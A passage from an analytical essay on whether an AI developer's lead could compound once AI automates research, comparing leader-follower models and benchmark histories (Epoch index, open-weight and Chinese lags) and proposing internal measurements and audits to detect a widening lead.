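This holds for r above 1. With r at 1.39, the threshold is about 12 for two followers, the same as for a single follower with twice the leader's compute, and about 50 for three. With r at 2, it is 4 for two followers and 9 for three. If r is 1 or less, no software lead is large enough. The comparison assumes that the followers waste no effort on coordination, which favours them. It also assumes that better software translates fully into research effort, which does not favour them.

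Getting followers to cooperate is difficult. A follower just behind the leader may prefer to try for first place alone, and every member of a joint effort gains by letting the others contribute more. Distant followers have less to lose by joining. In the patent race they would have quit, so even a small share of a joint success is better than what they could expect alone.

Followers may also learn more from each other than from the leader. Denrell and Fang, in *Competition, Shifting Leadership, and Industry Progress*, simulate firms that improve only by copying the best performer. Each firm makes many choices, such as how to organise production, and gets some of them right. If one firm starts far ahead, all the others copy it. They catch up, but lose good practices that the leader never had. If the firms start close together, first place changes hands, so they copy a wider range of rivals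 and the industry performs better in the end. The simulation exaggerates the loss of good practices because its firms can't discover anything themselves. For AI, the result suggests that followers should preserve what each does differently and not simply distil the leader's model.

### Can one developer outgrow the world?

A broader argument holds that no one can pull far ahead of everyone else, because growth depends on trade. A country or company that makes everything itself grows slowly, while one that trades shares the gains with its partners, so it can outgrow the rest of the world only while it is small. For example, the fast-growing Asian economies of the late twentieth century slowed as their incomes approached those of richer countries. Tesla's revenue grew by about 50% a year for a decade, but it started with a tiny share of the world's car sales.

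Suppose a company produces 1 unit a year and the rest of the world produces 99, and trade adds half a unit to each side's output. The company grows by 50% and the rest of the world by 0.5%. As long as they split the gains equally, the company can approach the size of the rest of the world but never pass it. But if the company kept three quarters of the gains, it could approach three times the size of the rest of the world. A leader whose AI nobody else can match might get such terms, because its customers would have to compete for access.

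An AI workforce also weakens the reason for trading. A car company buys software and legal advice partly because its engineers can't do everything, but a developer can assign copies of its AI to any work the AI can do. The leader can continue its software research without buying anything more, so the argument doesn't directly limit how good its software becomes. A leader with 5% of the world's compute for running AI would have as much AI labour as the rest of the world if its software were 19 times as good as everyone else's. In the earlier example of two developers that share nothing, the ratio gap passes 19 in month 16 if r is 1.39, but never gets near 19 if r is 0.69.

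The argument is much stronger for physical resources. Until the leader controls the whole chain of chip production, it depends on suppliers, which share in the gains and could refuse to sell. An AI system acting on its own would first have to find suppliers willing to deal with it.

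## Checking the models against how AI leads have behaved

If AI leads already reinforced themselves, the same developer would stay in first place, and its advantage, measured as a ratio, would grow faster the larger it became. Followers would also take longer to match each new record if the leader was gaining compute or keeping more of its methods secret.

The time followers take to reach the leader's current capability can't by itself show whether a lead is self-reinforcing, because this lag can stay constant or even shrink while the ratio of the leader's capability to the followers' grows. Testing for self-reinforcement therefore also requires a measure of capability.

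The Epoch Capabilities Index is the most useful public measure. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one point on it corresponds to software about 15% better, so a gap in points is proportional to the logarithm of a ratio. Five points correspond to a ratio gap of about 2, and ten points to about 4. Scores also depend on training compute, so this ratio reflects both better software and bigger training runs.

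### First place since GPT-4

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, stayed at the top of the index for 352 days. Epoch AI counts 17 more leading models up to June 2026, which stayed first for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest of these leads, at 98 days.

However, twelve of the new leaders were OpenAI models, and eight of those replaced another OpenAI model. By these scores, OpenAI was first on about 86% of the days between GPT-4's release and June 9, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. During that period, Anthropic led for 40 days in spring 2024 and 84 days that summer, and Google led for about three weeks in spring 2025 and again late that year. Leading most of the time shows that OpenAI had an advantage, but not that the advantage was growing.

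The table uses scores from Epoch AI to show how long another developer took to match some of the records.

| Record | Released | Score | First rival to match it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 126.2 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 352 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | 130.0 | o1-mini (OpenAI) | 84 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 142.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 98 |
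| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 147.1 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 216 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 153.1 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 126 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 2026 | 158.6 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | 161.7 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 47 |

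Rivals have not taken longer to catch up over time. They took 216 days to catch up with o3, but xAI's Grok 4 had come within 0.2 points of it after 84 days, well inside the margin of error. In the autumn of 2026 the lead changed even faster. Epoch AI reported in November that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had scored 169 and that Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten it with 174 on November 9. About a week later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

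OpenAI's lead seemed to compound for a few months before Anthropic erased it with one release. GPT-5.2 Pro was 2.0 points ahead of the best rival model when OpenAI released it in December 2025. OpenAI's next three records put it ahead by 1.2 points in February, 3.6 in March and 5.8 in April. As a ratio, the lead grew from about 1.3 to 2.2. Three or four releases by one developer are too few to show a trend, especially since a developer's lead always looks largest on the day it releases a model.

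Leads of a point or less on Epoch AI's index mean very little, because the 90% interval for each model is about six points wide. When Claude Fable 5 first appeared on the index, ProPakistani, a technology news site, reported a score of 161 against 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks and models. One later version showed GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, and another showed Fable 5 ahead by 0.8.

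A second index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, also shows no developer steadily widening its lead. Claude Fable 5 led in June with 60 points, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 took the lead in July with 61. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first in late October. By mid-November, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon third.

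### Open-weight and Chinese followers

The companies at the top all have a great deal of compute and money, so followers further back are a harder test. Many of them publish open-weight models, which anyone can download. If automated research were already widening leads, these followers should have fallen further behind during 2025 and 2026. AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite.

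Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated the open-weight lag for each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. They took the best open-weight model available that day and found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. To allow for measurement error, they recalculated the index many times on resampled benchmark results, and counted a model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

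The average lag was four months and the average gap eight points, compared with three months and seven points in an earlier Epoch AI study covering January 2023 to October 2025. The lag grew by a third, but the ratio gap only rose from about 2.7 to 3.1, and the 90% interval for the new gap, 7 to 11 points, includes the old value. The 5% rule also shortens the measured lag, which is six months if followers have to score strictly higher than the older model. Six months fits the eight-point gap better, since the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, or eight points in roughly seven months.

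Open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones in hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the two groups on the institute's own tests. In most of 2025, open-weight models matched closed models released six to ten months earlier. In mid-2026 the lag was four to seven months. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network comparison weaker because it rests on fewer tests. It also warns that open-weight models may not repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

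The index can be used to work out how far Chinese developers lag behind American ones. The table includes every Chinese model from January 2025 to early August 2026 that beat the previous Chinese best by at least a point, starting with DeepSeek-R1.

| Chinese model | Released | Score | Months since a US model first scored as high | Points behind the best US model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
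| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 142.0 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | March 2026 | 149.4 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.9 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 5.2 | 8.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

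The average lag rose from 4.1 months for the 2025 models to 5.5 months for the 2026 models, while the average gap doubled from 3.7 to 7.4 points. As a ratio, the gap rose from about 1.7 to 2.8. Between November 2025 and May 2026, the lag fell from 6.7 to 5.2 months, which on its own would have suggested that China was catching up, but the gap grew from 4.2 to 8.2 points.

This is the best public evidence of a widening lead, but it is weak. The trend looks stronger than it is because it starts with the release of DeepSeek-R1, when Chinese developers were unusually close to American ones. The latest model, Kimi K3, has reversed much of the widening since then. A widening gap between countries also need not come from automated research, since American developers have more compute too.

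Adjusting for training compute changes the software comparison considerably, so a gap on the index alone can't be read as a gap in software quality. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took less than a tenth as much training compute as GPT-5, which was released almost six months earlier, yet it scores only about two points lower. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, but if it is even roughly right, the follower needed less compute than the leader for almost the same result, perhaps because it could learn from published methods and the leader's outputs.

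### Separating a developer's own methods from its compute

Mertens and colleagues try to do this for the 809 models in their study. They use scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and convert each into log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones after a correction for guessing. They then fit the equation

log-odds of a right answer = effect of compute + effect of the period + effect of the developer + remainder

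The period effect captures progress that all developers share. The developer effect, which the study calls "secret sauce", is the extra performance that one company's models have at a given level of compute in a given period. The remainder is specific to a single model. Ten times more compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, so a developer whose effect is also 0.79 does as well as an average small developer that uses ten times as much compute.

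Across all the models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, developer effects 14% and shared progress about 7%. The other 47% is specific to individual models. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile uses its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. A single outstanding model is therefore poor evidence that its developer has a lasting advantage.

The regression results imply that OpenAI is about 10 times as efficient as a small developer, Anthropic 9 times and Google 6 times. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are too uncertain to distinguish either company statistically from a small developer or from the other. Companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia, which were not leading but made efficient small models, have the largest and clearest advantages.

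Mertens and colleagues compare Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top scorer in their first period, with GPT-4.5, the top scorer in the last. GPT-4.5's log-odds were 2.5 higher. More compute added 2.9, shared progress added 0.7, and the difference between the two developers' methods added 0.3. GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model, which subtracted 1.3.

Llama 2 is an odd starting point, because GPT-4 was already available and far better. If the comparison starts from GPT-4 instead, training compute grows about 190-fold by GPT-4.5 (using Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4) rather than 5,000-fold, and its contribution falls from 2.9 to about 1.8. That is still more than twice the contribution of shared progress, so compute remains the main explanation.

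These results count against the idea that secret methods kept the leaders ahead up to early 2025. They can't show whether such an advantage was growing, because the equation gives each developer one fixed effect for the whole study period. Mertens and colleagues had too few models to estimate separate effects for different periods. They also left out reasoning models, where much of the later progress took place.

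Secret methods may matter more once AI does the research. In the study, they make the most difference in small models, and a developer that can get the same ability from a smaller model can run more AI researchers on its chips.

Ignoring differences between developers can also distort estimates of software progress, and therefore of r. Anson Ho writes in an Epoch AI newsletter that one of his papers assumed all labs had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that progress might be up to nine times slower than that paper found.

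### Models the public can't use

Indexes of released models can't show what developers have in-house. AI companies use new systems internally first, as Chan and colleagues point out, and may keep some off the market.

The delay between announcing a model and releasing it can change which lab ranks first. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024 and released it 117 days later. In between, Google took first place on the Epoch index with Gemini 2.5 Pro and held it for about three weeks. OpenAI may have had the better model all along, although it may also have improved o3 before releasing it.

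Anthropic's lineup allows a direct comparison between restricted and public models. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) lists scores on RiemannBench, a test of research-level mathematics. The restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April, scored 43%, while the public Claude Opus 4.8, which came out in late May, scored 34%. Mythos 5 then scored 55%. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026) notes that outsiders couldn't test Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it publicly. Because of safeguards, the older Opus 4.8 answered in place of the public Fable 5 on about 8% of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis index.

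If every developer holds its models back for the same time, public releases still show the correct lag in months. But if the leader waits four months and the follower waits one, the leader is three months further ahead than public releases show. At 14 points a year, three months of progress is 3.5 points, as much as many of the gaps between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If AI doubled the pace of progress, the same three months would leave seven points of the lead out of the public record.

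Nobody outside the companies knows whether these delays are getting longer or differ between companies. A leader with a growing advantage would have reason to lengthen its delay, since selling its best model helps rivals catch up. The lag between public releases could then stay flat or shrink while the real lag grew.

Figures on how much AI speeds up each developer's research are just as uneven. Anthropic publishes the share of its code and research that AI completes, and METR has estimated the company's acceleration from the inside. OpenAI and Google have mostly described widespread use in words rather than numbers. Chan and colleagues quote Google as saying that AI helps with almost all work that involves writing code, "to different degrees depending on the task". We can't tell from such statements which company gains more from its own AI.

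### Tests that run out, and followers that study for them

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier in early 2026, and that Fable 5 scored 88% that June. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the company's model scored 98% on that tier, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, and 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench. A rival that also scores 100% on ExploitBench could still be far better or worse at hacking.

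Scores just below the maximum can also hide a lead. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Mythos 5 scored 99.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 96.7%, so Opus 4.8 lost about 16 times as many marks as Mythos 5. The Epoch index reduces this problem by combining more than 50 benchmarks of different difficulty, but new benchmarks must be added as fast as models solve the old ones.

Followers can also prepare for well-known tests. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models lag by about four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and by about eight to ten months on the eight private ones, whose questions outsiders can't see. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (2026) describes a new test of reasoning about furniture assembly that shows a lag of about seven months. Edwards and Emberson warn that the four-month figure may be too low, because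 open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

A follower trained on the leader's outputs can gain real ability and still lack much of what the leader knows. How far it lags also depends on the leader continuing to sell a good model. A follower that is four months behind with access to the leader's products might be a year behind without it. That comparison is untested, because no leader on record has cut everyone off.

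The measured lag also depends on how the months are counted. A lag "at the same level" measures how much older the matching closed model is, so it can be short even when the leader is far ahead. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a programmer writing as yaroslavvb (2026) finds that, on the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. GLM-5.2 scored 51 points, while the best closed model scored 60. Most lags also look shortest on the day a follower releases a model, then grow until its next release. Averaging the lag over every day, as Edwards and Emberson do, avoids this.

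### A record from before full automation

Even a perfect record of these years could not show whether leads will compound once AI does all the research, because by September 2026 AI still couldn't do all of it. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 failed some research debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers could complete in hours or days.

While people still do part of the work, a lead without spillovers widens only if r × x is above 1, where x is the percentage by which research effort rises when software improves by 1%. If r is 1.39, x has to be above 0.72. Cunningham and colleagues' estimates suggest that the loop was still below its threshold in spring 2026. The equation therefore predicts that leads would not compound for most of this period, whether r is 1.39 or 0.69. The record is consistent with that prediction, so it isn't evidence for one value over the other.

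This history does provide some evidence about spillovers. Several followers with their own compute have matched almost every record within a few months, even after September 2024, when progress on the index sped up from 6 to 14 points a year. Copying and independent research kept up with that acceleration, but fully automated research could bring a much larger one.

### What would show a lead compounding

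The Epoch index would probably react slowly. The table converts the earlier example with r = 1.39 into index points. In that example, two developers start six months apart with equal compute and fully automated research.

| Months from now | Ratio gap without spillovers | Index points | Ratio gap if spillovers halve it every 6 months | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
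| 6 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 4.9 | 11 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 17 | 35 | 25 | 2.1 | 5.3 |

Without spillovers, the gap grows by less than two points in the first six months, which is too little to distinguish from measurement error. The growth would be obvious after a year, but by then the follower would have only a few months before the gap became enormous. With spillovers, the gap at month 17 is almost the same as at the start, even though it has begun to widen again.

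Earlier warning would have to come from inside the companies. These measurements would be the most useful:

- Scores of each developer's best internal model, on the same unpublished tests and the same dates. A lead is compounding if the gap on a logarithmic scale keeps widening over several generations, and goes on widening after the follower has automated its research too. A gap that jumps once and then stays level is only the effect of automating first.
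- The date on which each developer starts using a model for research, next to the date on which customers get it. If the delay grows at the leader but not at its rivals, public lags understate the lead.
- Research output at the leader and the follower before and after each new model. The warning sign is a rise only at the leader that gets bigger with each generation.
- How much of a gap followers close each month, on private tests and without a new release from the leader to copy. This would give a first real estimate of the catch-up rate, μ. The danger sign is a μ that stays the same while the leader's growth rate climbs.
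- How each developer divides its spending between staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues want companies to report this so that researchers can estimate r. It would also show whether a widening lead comes from better research or simply from more chips.
- Each developer's generation time. The warning sign is a leader whose generations are shortening faster than its rivals'.

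Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require companies to give standard reports of this kind to officials and outside auditors, because current rules don't adequately cover how companies use AI in their own research. Reports from one company are not enough to answer questions about a lead, but an auditor with access to two rivals could run the same tests at both and publish only how the gap had changed, without revealing either company's methods to the other.
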